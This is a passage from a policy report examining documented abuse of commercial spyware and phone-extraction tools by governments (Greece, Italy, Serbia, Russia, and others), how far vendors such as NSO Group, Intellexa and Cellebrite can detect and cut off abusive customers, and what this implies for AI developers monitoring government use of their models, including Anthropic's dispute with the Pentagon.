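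The evidence against the Greek state is substantial but circumstantial, and nobody has produced direct proof that the EYP, Greece's intelligence service, used Predator or asked anyone else to. The International Press Institute's *Greece* (2026) reports that the EYP wiretapped Koukakis in the summer of 2020, citing national security, and stopped on the day he asked the communications regulator whether he was being wiretapped. The institute also says Predator surveillance began as soon as the wiretap ended, but its own dates put the infection in 2021, which weakens that link. The overlap in targets is stronger evidence, since a third of all the people infected with Predator in Greece were under EYP wiretaps at the same time. A private operator choosing its own targets would be unlikely to pick so many of the same people by chance.

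The head of the EYP lost his job in 2022. OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, reported that in July 2024 the Supreme Court's prosecutor cleared every state agency, including the police. The prosecutor's investigation had large gaps. Arab News' *Greek court to deliver verdict on 2022 spyware scandal* says that investigators questioned only two proven victims and did not ask for the bank records of the company that marketed the software. They also did not question the employees who hurriedly moved the company's servers out of the office in December 2021.

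On 26 February 2026 an Athens court convicted Dilian and three business associates of illegally accessing private communications and data. Amnesty International's *Greece* (2026) gives the sentence as 126 years and eight months each, suspended until the appeal. Under Greek law they would serve eight years. The International Press Institute says these are probably the first convictions anywhere of people in the spyware trade over illegal surveillance of a journalist. The judge sent material to prosecutors, saying the four seemed to have acted with "unknown third parties", possibly Greek or foreign intelligence officers.

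Prosecutors at Greece's Supreme Court have declined to pursue the case. In April one of them ruled that the trial had produced no new facts, To Vima reported. In July it emerged that Dilian had told an Israeli court in a filing that he sold Predator to Greek state authorities. He called the sale "entirely legal" and denied any part in illegal surveillance, according to Politis' *New Filing in Israel Reignites Greek Wiretapping Case*. His statement contradicts the government, though he has an interest in presenting the state as his customer. In August a new prosecutor still refused four requests to reopen the case. One of his reasons, To Vima reported, was that Dilian and the other convicted defendants cannot be witnesses because they are themselves involved. Κοντοπούλου (2026) reported in *Υποκλοπές* ("Wiretaps") that the same office shelved an espionage complaint by an EYP officer in November.

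The four convicted defendants' appeal was set for 11 December 2026. Eight victims are also suing Intellexa and people they link to it for €1 million each, according to The Straits Times' *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages* (2026). Koukakis has taken Greece to the European Court of Human Rights, arguing that the authorities never investigated his case properly (Dnews, *Greek Predator Spyware Case Moves to European Human-Rights Court*, 2026).

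Government-only sale failed whether Dilian or the government is telling the truth. By Dilian's account, a European government bought Predator and somebody used it against ministers and journalists. By the government's account, a tool meant only for states was in private hands.

### Graphite in Italy

Paragon Solutions, an Israeli company, presented itself as the ethical spyware vendor and promised to sell its product, Graphite, only to democracies. Its Italian customers were the foreign and domestic intelligence services, AISE and AISI.

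In early 2025 WhatsApp warned a number of people that spyware called Graphite had targeted them. One was Francesco Cancellato, editor-in-chief of the news site Fanpage, which had exposed links between young fascists and Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's party. Others worked for Mediterranea, a group that rescues migrants at sea. The Reuters Institute's *Two Italian journalists’ phones were infiltrated with spyware* reports that a parliamentary committee, after a four-month investigation, found in June 2025 that Italy's intelligence services had spied on the Mediterranea activists but not on Cancellato. They had apparently spied on the activists legally and under three successive prime ministers. The committee doubted that Graphite had infected Cancellato's phone.

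Paragon had offered to help check whether its system had been used against the journalist. The intelligence services refused to let it audit their logs, calling the proposal invasive and impossible to verify, Il Sole 24 Ore reported. Paragon said it ended its Italian contracts because of the refusal.

Prosecutors in Rome and Naples then had police specialists and university professors examine seven people's phones (Cronache della Campania's *Paragon case* (2026)). In March 2026 the prosecutors confirmed that somebody had hacked Cancellato and two activists at the same time in late 2024 (Kirchgaessner and Giuffrida's *Italy* (2026)). Particle News reports in a summary that all three intrusions happened within two and a half hours on the night of 14 December. It also reports that investigators gained access to AISI's Graphite servers, whose logs recorded the operations against the activists,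 Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia, but none against Cancellato.

The committee was therefore wrong to doubt the infection, but it may have been right that AISI was not responsible. Another customer might have attacked Cancellato on the same night, or the logs might be incomplete. The timing makes coincidence hard to believe, but it does not show who attacked him. Meloni's government denies any involvement. Israel had not answered the prosecutors' requests for information after more than a year, according to Wanted in Rome's *Paragon's Spyware Infected Phones in Italy* (2026), and nobody has been charged.

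Even without Cancellato, Italy weakens the case for relying on sales to democracies as a safeguard. Italian agencies used Graphite on people who rescue migrants, and the parliamentary committee found nothing apparently illegal in it, so a promise to respect local law would not have protected the rescuers.

### What forensic evidence can prove

A phone keeps records of the programs it has run, the data they sent and the accounts that contacted it. Spyware often fails to erase all its traces. Examiners copy these records and search them for signs they have seen on other infected phones, such as the name of a disguised program. They also check whether the timing of the signs is consistent. On Kouloglou's phone, for example, an email address linked to the attackers appeared in the records of Apple's smart-home software at 10:16. Two minutes later, a program that Citizen Lab recognised as Pegasus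 began using mobile data. Apple had also sent him spyware warnings on three dates, but he did not recall seeing them.

These methods can show convincingly that spyware was on a phone, but they rarely show who operated it. To identify the operator, investigators need other evidence, such as an email address the operator also used elsewhere, the choice of victims or the customer's own logs.

Finding no spyware on a phone is weak evidence that it was never infected, because phones overwrite old records and people replace their phones. Scott-Railton and colleagues say they may have missed other infections on Kouloglou's phone. The Italian experts reportedly found traces on only three of the seven phones, and those three all ran Android. Yet Citizen Lab had earlier confirmed Graphite on one of the other four, an iPhone belonging to Cancellato's colleague Ciro Pellegrino.

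For the Pegasus Project of 2021, journalists obtained a list of 50,000 phone numbers that NSO's customers had apparently selected as of interest. They identified more than 1,000 of these possible targets, including 189 journalists, 85 human rights activists and more than 600 politicians and officials. Amnesty International's laboratory examined 67 phones from the list and found that 23 had been infected with Pegasus and 14 showed signs of an attempted infection. The other 30 tests were inconclusive. These proportions can't be applied to the whole list, because the owners who agreed to a test were not a random sample.

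### How many buyers have abused these tools

Feldstein and Kot briefly describe what each of 74 governments bought or did between 2011 and 2023. For 34 governments (46%), they report or allege use against journalists, activists, dissidents, political opponents or civil society groups. This count leaves out borderline cases such as Ghana, where they mention only "possible use" against journalists, and Indonesia, where the victims were religious and sexual minorities.

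The evidence for the 34 countries varies widely. For Ecuador it consists of leaked documents, and for Panama, accusations against a former president. A stricter count includes only countries where Citizen Lab, Amnesty International or similar groups have published forensic findings and where other evidence suggests the government was responsible. That leaves about 20 (27%): Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Egypt, El Salvador, Ethiopia, Greece, Hungary, India, Italy, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Morocco, Poland, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Serbia, Spain, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. Greece and Italy are the most doubtful, because their governments deny responsibility for the best-known infections there.

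| Type of government | Buyers | Reported or alleged abuse | Forensic findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracies | 14 | 4 (29%) | 3 (21%) |
| Electoral democracies | 16 | 7 (44%) | 2 (13%) |
| Electoral autocracies | 31 | 16 (52%) | 9 (29%) |
| Closed autocracies | 13 | 7 (54%) | 6 (46%) |
| All | 74 | 34 (46%) | 20 (27%) |

Both counts miss hidden abuse. To confirm an attack, a victim has to suspect something, find a laboratory and hand over a phone that still holds the evidence. Kouloglou did this more than three years after the attacks. Journalists and researchers also concentrate on a few vendors. Feldstein and Kot suspect this is partly why NSO Group, FinFisher and Hacking Team appear so often in their data. Hacking Team also had a huge leak in 2015. A government that bought from an obscure company may have no recorded abuse only because nobody has investigated it.

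The share of buyers that have committed some abuse is therefore probably well above 27%, and could be above 46%. The forensic evidence is almost no help in estimating the share of *uses* that are abusive, because researchers at labs such as Citizen Lab examine the phones of people they expect governments to spy on, and rarely those of drug traffickers. The share of examined phones that are infected therefore can't be used to estimate what share of a government's targets are journalists. Calculating a rate of abuse per use would require each customer's full list of targets, which governments keep secret.

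### Does the type of government predict abuse?

A vendor that refused to sell to any of the 44 autocracies would have turned away 23 of the 34 governments with reported abuse and kept the other 11. Refusing 44 of the 74 buyers at random would have excluded about 20 of the 34 on average, so on these figures the regime test is only slightly better than random refusal. Selling only to liberal democracies would have done better, leaving 4 reported abusers among 14 customers, or 5 if Italy is added.

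The table probably understates how well regime type predicts abuse, because democracies are better at exposing it. Greek victims could go to court, and Italian prosecutors could examine an intelligence service's servers. In a closed autocracy, a victim may be in prison or too frightened to speak.

The table also counts every abusive government equally, however serious the harm. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, investigators found Pegasus on the phones of people close to him, and Feldstein and Kot think the killers probably used it to plan the murder. Bahrain used data from Cellebrite's phone-extraction tools when prosecuting and torturing dissidents. Refusing to sell to autocracies could prevent much of the worst harm even if it excluded only a modest share of abusive governments.

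Screening customers by regime type would not make the remaining customers safe. Feldstein and Kot conclude that any kind of government may misuse spyware when oversight is weak. A better test would be based on the particular agency's record and oversight: whether an independent judge approves each target, whether someone outside the agency can read the logs, and what happened after the last scandal. Greece and Italy would have passed a test of regime type but might have failed this one.

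### Agencies and individual officers

In most of the documented cases, the choice of targets suggests that an institution or its political leaders directed the surveillance. An officer acting alone would have little reason to monitor dozens of Catalan politicians. But the motives for some abuse are partly personal. In Panama, according to Feldstein and Kot, investigators accused a former president of using Pegasus against political enemies, business rivals and a mistress, as part of the illegal tracking of about 150 people.

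Abuse by rogue officers and abuse by an agency's leaders need different remedies. An agency can catch a rogue officer by requiring a second person to approve each target and by checking the logs, and it has good reason to do so. These controls fail when the agency's leaders want the surveillance, because they appoint the people who approve the targets and check the logs. Only an outsider, such as a judge or a parliamentary committee, can then stop it.

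A victim's phone looks much the same in both situations, so forensic analysis usually cannot tell them apart. This is one reason the missing entry for Cancellato in AISI's logs matters. If the logs are complete, the attacker was probably another customer. Otherwise, investigators would need to know whether one officer deleted an entry or the service kept some operations off the record.

Misuse by individual officers may be a bigger part of the problem with phone-extraction tools than with spyware, because many more people use them. More than 2,000 American law enforcement agencies have bought these tools, which they use to investigate violent crimes but also shoplifting and graffiti. Feldstein and Kot write that without clear rules, individual officers or agencies decide what is appropriate. Nobody has good figures for how often they make the wrong decision. Estimates based on famous spyware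 victims would miss cases such as an officer searching an ex-partner's phone.

### What is known about lawful use

Some governments appear to use spyware as vendors intend. Canada's national police used it in ten investigations between 2018 and 2020. Germany's federal criminal police bought Pegasus for selected operations against terrorism and organised crime, and Dutch authorities used it to track down a suspect. Feldstein and Kot, who report all three examples, accept that spyware may be justified as a last resort against a specific serious crime or grave threat.

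This evidence is thin. It mostly shows what an agency bought and the kind of case it had in mind, not what the police achieved or how much information they collected about innocent people. Independent researchers have examined many alleged victims' phones but very few successful investigations. Vendors and police could reduce this imbalance by giving an oversight body the number of targets, the offences involved and the results, without naming anyone.

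Another problem with counting governments equally is that some may use the tool much more than others. Canada's count was ten investigations, while the Predator operation in Greece had more than 90 targets in two years. If the heaviest users are also the worst abusers, journalists and opponents could make up a larger share of targets than abusive governments make up of customers. If most heavy users are ordinary detectives pursuing criminals, that share of targets could be far smaller.

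### What carries over to AI

Given the record of spyware, AI developers have good reason not to treat a customer as safe just because it is a government, even a democratic one. The Greek dispute also shows why a developer should establish exactly who will operate its model, since it may be dealing with the state through a private supplier. And if an agency won't let outsiders see its logs, as happened in Italy, a developer may learn of abuse only from a newspaper.

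Abuse rates for spyware cannot be applied to general AI models. Every use of spyware intrudes on someone, but even a repressive ministry might use a general model mostly for office work. Abusive requests could then be a tiny share of its total and still harm many people. Developers should therefore count abusive operations and victims rather than report abuse as a percentage of all requests.

Wider use could also make individual officials responsible for a much larger share of the abuse. An intelligence service may give Pegasus to a small team, but a government may give a general-purpose AI model to tens of thousands of employees, most of whom would never have had access to spyware.

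Abuse of AI may also be harder for outsiders to discover. Pegasus leaves traces on a victim's phone, and nearly everything in this record came to light because someone found them. If an agency used a model to search messages it had already intercepted, or to compile profiles of government critics, it would leave no traces on the victims' phones. The evidence would be in the developer's logs or, if the model ran on a closed government network, only in the agency's own logs.

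## Whether sellers can detect and stop abuse by government customers

Some people accept sales to governments but think vetting works only if the seller also limits what customers may do, watches for abuse and cuts off offenders. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab similarly argues that Cellebrite, an Israeli company that makes phone-extraction tools, should remotely disable its devices after credible reports of abuse (The Next Web, 2026). He also wants Cellebrite to watermark the data its devices extract, so that investigators can trace it to a particular device.

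Enforcement of this kind can fail in several ways. The seller may never learn of the abuse, or may learn of it and do nothing, or the tool may keep working after the cut-off. These failures multiply. Suppose a seller learns of half of all abuse, acts on half of what it learns, and acts early enough to prevent half of the harm in those cases. It then prevents only an eighth of the harm. To prevent half of it, the seller would need a success rate of about 80% at every stage. (Fear of losing the tool may also deter some customers, which this sum leaves out.)

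### NSO Group's enforcement figures

NSO Group, the maker of Pegasus, has published some figures on how it enforces its contracts. Its *NSO Transparency Report*, published in 2021, gives the figures for 2020, and its 2023 report gives those for the next three years. The Jerusalem Post gives an earlier count, and Villpress' *NSO Group’s 2025 Transparency Report Draws Criticism* summarises the figures for 2024.

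| Period | Cases examined | Where the allegations came from | Customers cut off | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to December 2019 | – | – | 3 | 250 million shekels |
| 2020 | 12, including 5 full investigations | 11 of the 12 from outside | 1 | – |
| 2021 to 2023 | 39 reports, 19 investigations | "Vast majority" from outside | 6 suspended or terminated | $57 million |
| 2024 | 3 investigations | – | 1 | – |
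| 2025 | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out |

By mid-2021, NSO said it had disconnected five customers for misuse since 2016. It had also ended dealings with five others over human rights concerns. NSO estimated that this cost it more than $100 million in revenue, a substantial sum for a company of its size, so the enforcement was more than symbolic. NSO had 56 customers at the end of 2023 and had suspended or dropped six in the preceding years.

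The figures also show that the company rarely finds abuse by itself. In 2020, 11 of its 12 reviews began with a whistleblower outside the company, a news story or a report from a campaign group. Seven of the 12 went no further because there was too little information or the complaint clearly had nothing to do with Pegasus. Of the five full investigations, one ended in a termination, two ended in extra safeguards, and two were still open when the report came out.

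A company that relies on outsiders to detect abuse will miss any abuse they don't notice. NSO Group reported a "significant decrease" in misuse reports during 2022 and 2023 and credited its compliance work. But in those years a Pegasus customer infected the phone of the MEP Stelios Kouloglou, and nobody found out until 2026. The decrease in reports may mean that there was less abuse, or only that fewer victims noticed it.

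NSO's Pegasus logs what each operator does, including the phones targeted, and the customer cannot alter or delete the log. But NSO can audit it only during an investigation and with the customer's permission. The contract obliges customers to cooperate. In 2021 NSO wrote that refusal "shall lead to immediate suspension", but in its 2023 report it wrote only that refusal "can result in" suspension. It added that there are "obvious and serious limits" to what a private company can require of a sovereign government.

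An independent auditor could read a random sample of each customer's log every year without showing the targets' names to NSO. These audits would find some abuse before newspapers reported it and provide the missing figure for the share of uses that are abusive. Governments would probably resist, as Italy's intelligence services did when Paragon asked to see their logs.

NSO dropped the enforcement figures from its report on 2025, so readers cannot tell whether it investigated or cut off any customers that year. It published the report while seeking to re-enter the American market.

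### WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO

NSO usually answers accusations of abuse by saying that its customers run Pegasus. Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025) quotes a 2023 letter in which NSO told the EU's data protection supervisor that it "does not operate Pegasus and is not privy to the data collected". A lawsuit by WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, has made it hard to defend the claim that NSO does not operate Pegasus.

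WhatsApp announced in October 2019 that attackers had used Pegasus against 1,400 of its users in 20 countries that spring. At least 100 of them were human rights defenders, journalists or other members of civil society, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. As a platform, WhatsApp has no contract with NSO's customers and no reason to protect them, and it can notice attacks by any of them that come through its service.

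WhatsApp told the court that a customer only had to enter a phone number, and NSO's system carried out the rest of the attack. On 17 October 2025, Judge Phyllis Hamilton found that NSO itself had improperly used WhatsApp's infrastructure to target the 1,400 users, and ordered it to stop targeting the platform. NSO had warned her that such an order could "force NSO out of business", according to an article republished by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. That warning suggests NSO took part in the attacks, since an order to stop them would otherwise have posed little threat to the company.

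The case therefore shows that NSO can stop a customer it no longer trusts, because the attack depends on a system that the company builds and maintains. NSO may well not know whose number a customer has entered, or why, but its denials conflate knowing this with being able to stop the customer.

A jury awarded WhatsApp more than $167 million in its case against NSO. The judge cut the award to $4 million but made the injunction against NSO permanent and refused to suspend it during NSO's appeal, according to *Meta alleges NSO violated spyware injunction with new WhatsApp attacks*. NSO says Pegasus accounted for all of its sales in 2025.

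On 8 June 2026, Meta and WhatsApp asked the judge to hold NSO in contempt and impose fines that rise until it obeys. According to The Wire (2026), they said NSO had begun violating the order "almost immediately" and was still doing so. Meta said it investigated suspicious messages that users had reported and traced them to attempts to lure people to malicious websites outside WhatsApp. It also says it caught NSO creating test accounts and groups, according to Security Affairs' *Meta Accuses NSO of Violating WhatsApp Court Injunction*. These are one party's allegations, but if the judge accepts the claim about test accounts, it would be further evidence that the seller takes part in preparing attacks.

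### Intellexa's access to its customers' systems

Intellexa, which makes Predator, could apparently see much more than NSO says it can. The evidence is a mid-2023 training video for Intellexa's support staff, leaked to the news organisations Inside Story and Haaretz and to WAV Research Collective. Amnesty International checked the technical details for them.

In the video, an instructor uses TeamViewer, a commercial remote-access program, to connect to a customer's Predator system. At least ten customers appear in the program's list under code names such as Dragon and Falcon. A trainee asks whether this is a test system, and the instructor replies that it is a live "customer environment". A staff member browses the system's records for half an hour. They include a failed attempt to infect a phone in Kazakhstan and show the malicious link, the phone's software versions and its internet address.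 A login page for what Amnesty believes is the customer's main control panel is also open, with the username already filled in. The customer uses that panel to add targets and read the stolen data.

The video shows no sign that the customer approved the connection. Amnesty adds that Intellexa may not have had this access to every customer or at all times. A lawyer for Tal Dilian, Intellexa's founder, replied that Dilian had not "operated any cyber system in Greece or anywhere else".

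A spyware vendor's ignorance of its customers' abuse is partly a choice. Intellexa's staff had technical access to information that could have exposed abuse, but they appear to have used that access for maintenance and training. Victims, journalists and outside laboratories uncovered the abuse of Intellexa's Predator spyware in Greece and Egypt.

Vendors also have a legal reason not to monitor their customers. Amnesty points out that a company directly involved in operating its product may be liable when a customer misuses it. A vendor that monitored its customers closely would also know about abuse and have to explain why it kept doing business with them. Lawmakers could reverse this incentive by making vendors liable for abuse that reasonable monitoring would have caught.

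### Cellebrite in Serbia, Kenya and Russia

Cellebrite's response in Serbia is one of the clearer examples of a seller acting on evidence. Amnesty International's *A Digital Prison* (2024) describes how Serbian police took Slaviša Milanov, a local journalist, to a station in February 2024 after what looked like a routine traffic stop and asked him to leave his phone at reception. When he got it back, the mobile data and wi-fi were off. He knew this could be a sign of hacking and contacted Amnesty, which found traces of a Cellebrite product on the phone.

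Amnesty International published its report in December 2024. On 25 February 2025, Cellebrite announced that it had investigated the claims and was temporarily suspending the customers concerned from using its products. In *Serbia* (2025), Amnesty welcomed the decision and asked the company to improve its checks before reinstating any customer. The victim had noticed the problem himself, and a year passed between the traffic stop and the suspension.

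In Kenya, Citizen Lab found that someone had used Cellebrite's tools on the phone of Boniface Mwangi, an activist and politician, after his arrest. This evidence was also forensic, but according to a letter from Citizen Lab (2026), Cellebrite's public relations firm said the company does not "comment on specifics as a matter of policy". The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre (2026) asked why the Serbian allegations had led to an investigation and the Kenyan ones had not. Cellebrite may have reasons it cannot share. But if a seller decides case by case and in private, its customers cannot know what conduct would lose them access to the product, so the threat of losing it deters them less.

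A government can keep using a seller's tools after being cut off, as Russia did with Cellebrite's. In 2020, an Israeli lawyer petitioned a court over the company's sales to Russia's Investigative Committee, which prosecutes many of the Kremlin's opponents. Cellebrite cancelled its Russian contracts in March 2021. Three months later, Russian authorities used its tools on the iPhone of Andrey Pivovarov, an opposition activist who later received a four-year prison sentence. Citizen Lab's *Russia Breaks Into Human Rights Activist’s Phone With Cellebrite* confirmed the tools' use from traces on the phone and the Russian authorities' own expert report.

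The cancellation stopped updates, but the equipment could work offline and much of it kept functioning. Cellebrite states in its licence agreement that it can disable the technology remotely, though Citizen Lab cites earlier reporting that this feature was missing or ineffective. Cellebrite replied that any continued use was "entirely unauthorized" and that old equipment soon becomes useless against new phones. The second claim is probably true, and it means that a cut-off works gradually. It was too slow to protect Pivovarov, whose phone the old equipment could still open.

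The company says it is moving all its licences to subscriptions, after which a device will stop working as soon as its licence expires. This easy change is a real improvement, because a seller that can turn its product off has much more to threaten a customer with.

### What an AI developer can see

A developer of hosted AI models is much better placed to detect abuse than any of these vendors. By default, it has access to the text of every request, any attached documents, and the model's answer. It can run automatic checks on all of this, have staff review what the checks flag, and look for patterns across weeks of activity. Anthropic itself detected the Chinese state-sponsored hackers who misused its coding agent in 2025. NSO's reports describe very little detection of that kind.

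The developer sees a government customer's requests but has to guess their purpose. Suppose an interior ministry asks a model to translate 10,000 messages and list the people who appear in them most often. The request looks the same whether the messages belong to a trafficking ring or to an opposition party. The developer doesn't know who the people are, or whether a judge signed a warrant. Hacking is easier to police than the kind of surveillance governments have most often abused, because code that attacks a power company looks suspicious whoever asks for it, while translating and sorting messages looks like ordinary office work.

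Some customers negotiate **zero data retention**, which means that the developer does not store their requests and answers after processing them. Companies want this to protect trade secrets and patients' records, and governments want it for similar reasons. An automatic filter can still block a dangerous request as it arrives, but the developer cannot later connect twenty harmless-looking requests made over a month. If a newspaper accuses the customer of abuse, the developer has no record of the requests to check, only bills showing how much the customer used and when. Anthropic's normal requirement that Mythos customers let it keep their data for a period therefore matters more for government customers than its identity checks do.

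On a classified network, the developer may see nothing of how its model is used, because the model runs on the government's secure computers and the agency keeps the logs. The developer could ask cleared staff to review them, but only if the agency agrees. Cutting off the customer is also harder, since a copy installed on a closed network may keep working without updates, as Cellebrite's equipment did in Russia. The contract could include a licence that expires unless renewed and a permanent log that an inspector outside the agency can read. Without terms like these, the developer knows less than NSO, which can ask for a log that its customers cannot change.

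### Microsoft and Unit 8200

A 2025 episode shows what a large hosting company could detect when it had promised not to look at a customer's data. On 6 August the Guardian, working with the Israeli magazine +972, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had been storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service since 2022. Sources told the reporters that the unit had lacked the capacity to hold "an entire population's phone calls". *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) recounts that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held some 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025.

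Microsoft's terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company had reviewed its Israeli business that spring after earlier criticism, and said in May that it believed it had kept its human rights commitments. The August report led it to review that business again. On 25 September it told the defence ministry that it was disabling specified subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services.

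In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft president Brad Smith (2025) explained to employees how the company had reached the decision. Microsoft examined its own records, including financial statements and staff messages, without opening the customer's files. It found evidence of storage use in the Netherlands and of AI use that supported parts of the Guardian's reporting. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had "information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Microsoft needed journalists to tell it where to look, even though it held the data and had a rule against this use of it.

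The cut-off came seven weeks after the article. According to Guardian reporting republished by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, the unit appears to have moved the calls out of the Netherlands within days of publication, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Israeli military officials told local media that they had backed up the data and that losing the service did not damage their operations. They had an interest in saying so, but the account is plausible.

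Microsoft's action made the programme more expensive and more public, and it showed other customers that the company would enforce its rule. But it probably stopped little surveillance. Approved customers also find substitutes, and a well-funded intelligence service with weeks of warning will find them faster than most.

Yotam Berger, a legal researcher at Stanford who used to cover the West Bank for Haaretz, sees companies like Microsoft as a useful check because courts tend to defer to the state on security and agencies rarely restrain themselves. But he also sees that security agencies may stop relying on companies if companies cut them off often. It is also unclear how far a company's objection should extend. Microsoft withdrew cloud storage, but an intelligence unit also uses Windows and Excel.

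### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Microsoft was enforcing its terms against a foreign ministry. Anthropic tried to set terms for its own government, and the result was very different.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The two sides later negotiated over how the military could use Claude, and Anthropic asked for assurances that it would not use the models for two purposes:

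- fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding to fire
- mass surveillance inside the United States.

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", and its talks with the company failed, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The government then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The designation restricts the military's use of Claude and bars defence contractors from using it on Pentagon work.

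Nobody was asking to use Claude illegally, so the two positions differ only where the law allows a use that Anthropic wanted to exclude, or where the law is unclear. New technology tends to produce many such cases. For example, a law written when analysts had to read messages one at a time may permit mass surveillance once a model can read all of them.

One reason the government gave for refusing any limit was that a military cannot depend on a supplier whose restrictions might interfere with essential operations. Eastman's *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (2026) presents this as the central point of the case. The government also argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was itself a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A commander could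 be relying on a model when the company decides to change it or switch it off.

Officers need to know that their equipment will work, and American voters did not elect Anthropic to decide how the country defends itself. These are serious arguments, but mainly for buying from another company. The Pentagon could have let the contract lapse, as it can with any supplier whose terms it dislikes. The designation went further because it also affected Anthropic's business with other firms.

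Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, with opposite results. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful and, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, considered it unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had enough grounds to conclude that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk of the kind the law covers. Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws.

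On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The September ruling was still in force in mid-November, so the restrictions were too. Meanwhile, other parts of the government were working with Anthropic on who should get Mythos.

The two exclusions might not have achieved much, because Anthropic would have had little chance of noticing a violation on a classified network. Even so, a written promise gives officials something to cite if they receive a troubling order, and it gives an inspector or a congressional committee a standard to apply. The government evidently thought the wording mattered too, since it could have agreed to the exclusions and then ignored them, but it didn't.

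### When the customer can punish the seller

Enforcing terms always costs the seller something, and how much depends on the customer. NSO lost $57 million by enforcing its terms against six customers, but they could do little to it except stop paying. Serbia's police had no leverage over Cellebrite. Microsoft gave up part of one ministry's business and kept the rest, including its cybersecurity work in Israel. Anthropic risked a $200 million contract and then lost work with Pentagon contractors as well, which could be worth far more.

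A seller's terms therefore protect best against abuse by foreign governments and small agencies, and least against abuse by the government that regulates the seller. The American government is probably the customer most able to misuse an American frontier model, and it is the one that Anthropic and OpenAI are least able to refuse. Their competitors have also seen what happened, and any of them can win the work by setting fewer conditions. The San Francisco ruling offers some protection because it suggests that a company can go to court if officials punish it for what it says, but the Washington ruling limits that protection wherever the government can describe the company's conditions as a security risk.

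Use-based control depends on the developer being able to monitor a customer and withdraw the model, but the Pentagon treated Anthropic's power over its models as the danger. A cautious agency will therefore demand a copy on its own network, where the developer can see and do very little. Each time a seller cuts off a security agency, other agencies have more reason to make sure that the seller can't do the same to them.

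Congress could avoid this problem by writing limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance into law. The limits would apply to every supplier's model, so the Pentagon could not evade them by changing suppliers, and no company would have to risk its business to defend them. Someone outside the agency would still need access to the logs.

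## What export licences, blacklists and court limits have achieved

Since 2013, governments have also acted against spyware sellers by requiring export licences, blacklisting vendors and freezing the assets of people who run them. These measures shut some companies out of most of their markets and helped to close several. No study seems to have measured whether fewer journalists and activists are under surveillance as a result.

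### The 2013 Wassenaar controls

The Wassenaar Arrangement's 2013 change covered intrusion software and systems for searching network traffic. For spyware, the entry covers the equipment and programs that create, deliver and command the software, but not the copy on the victim's phone, so someone who carries an infected phone abroad is not exporting a controlled product.

The arrangement has no common test for who may buy, and each government decides when to refuse a licence. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) concludes that the change has done little to restrict sales. Israel is not a member but copies the list into its own law.

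The first wording also worried defenders. A researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign company's software may need to send the company code that exploits it, which could have required a licence. Roberts and colleagues recount that security researchers objected and that members revised the text after a long delay. The 2017 revision exempted reporting flaws and responding to attacks. Anyone who writes export controls for AI hacking tools will face the same difficulty.

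### Hacking Team and FinFisher

Hacking Team, a company in Milan, was an early test of the new controls. Researchers had found in 2012 that the United Arab Emirates used its spyware against the activist Ahmed Mansoor, and in 2014 Human Rights Watch documented that Ethiopia had used it against journalists and opposition members abroad. Italy's economic development ministry nevertheless gave the company a global licence in 2015, which let it export to many countries without seeking approval for each sale.

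The ministry withdrew that licence in spring 2016, after a breach exposed Hacking Team's internal emails. The company then had to apply separately for each sale outside the EU, but could still sell inside it. It became Memento Labs in 2019. Globes' *Export controls strangling Israel's cyberattack industry* listed it in April 2022 among European firms that stricter rules had put out of action. But in 2025 the security company Kaspersky linked Memento's new spyware, Dante, to attacks in Russia and Belarus, and Memento's chief executive confirmed that Dante was its product. Losing the licence may have reduced the company's sales, but it did not put the company out of business.

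The German company FinFisher is accused of selling surveillance software without a licence. Munich prosecutors allege that four former executives sold it to Turkish intelligence for spying on the opposition, according to DW's *Germany charges executives for selling spyware to Turkey* (2023). Export Compliance Daily's *Germany Charges Spyware Firm With Violating Dual-Use Export Controls* (2023) reports that, according to prosecutors, the managers never applied for a German licence. The contract named a Bulgarian company as the seller, but Bulgaria had not issued a licence either, The Local reported.

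GFF, a German civil liberties group, says the export probably took place between October 2016 and June 2017. GFF and three other organisations filed complaints in 2019. According to ECCHR, a human rights legal organisation in Berlin, police searched FinFisher's offices in October 2020, prosecutors seized the companies' accounts, and the business filed for insolvency in March 2022. The charges came in May 2023, about six years after the export. No public report of a trial or verdict had appeared by December 2026.

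The investigation stopped FinFisher from trading, which the Italian ministry did not achieve with Hacking Team. But prosecutors acted only after outsiders found the spyware and complained. GFF says such prosecutions have been rare because vendors spread their business over companies in several countries.

### What the European Union's licence counts show

The EU rewrote its rules in 2021, partly in response to such cases. The new regulation requires national authorities to consider a destination's human rights record. It also refers them to the EU's common rules on arms exports, which require governments to refuse a licence if there is a "clear risk" of the export being used for internal repression. Human Rights Watch objects that a duty to "consider" the record is too weak.

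The regulation also has a catch-all clause, which requires a licence for a surveillance product that is not on the control list if the buyer may use it for repression or serious human rights violations. The clause depends heavily on exporters to notice the risk and tell the authorities, and an exporter that does so may lose the sale.

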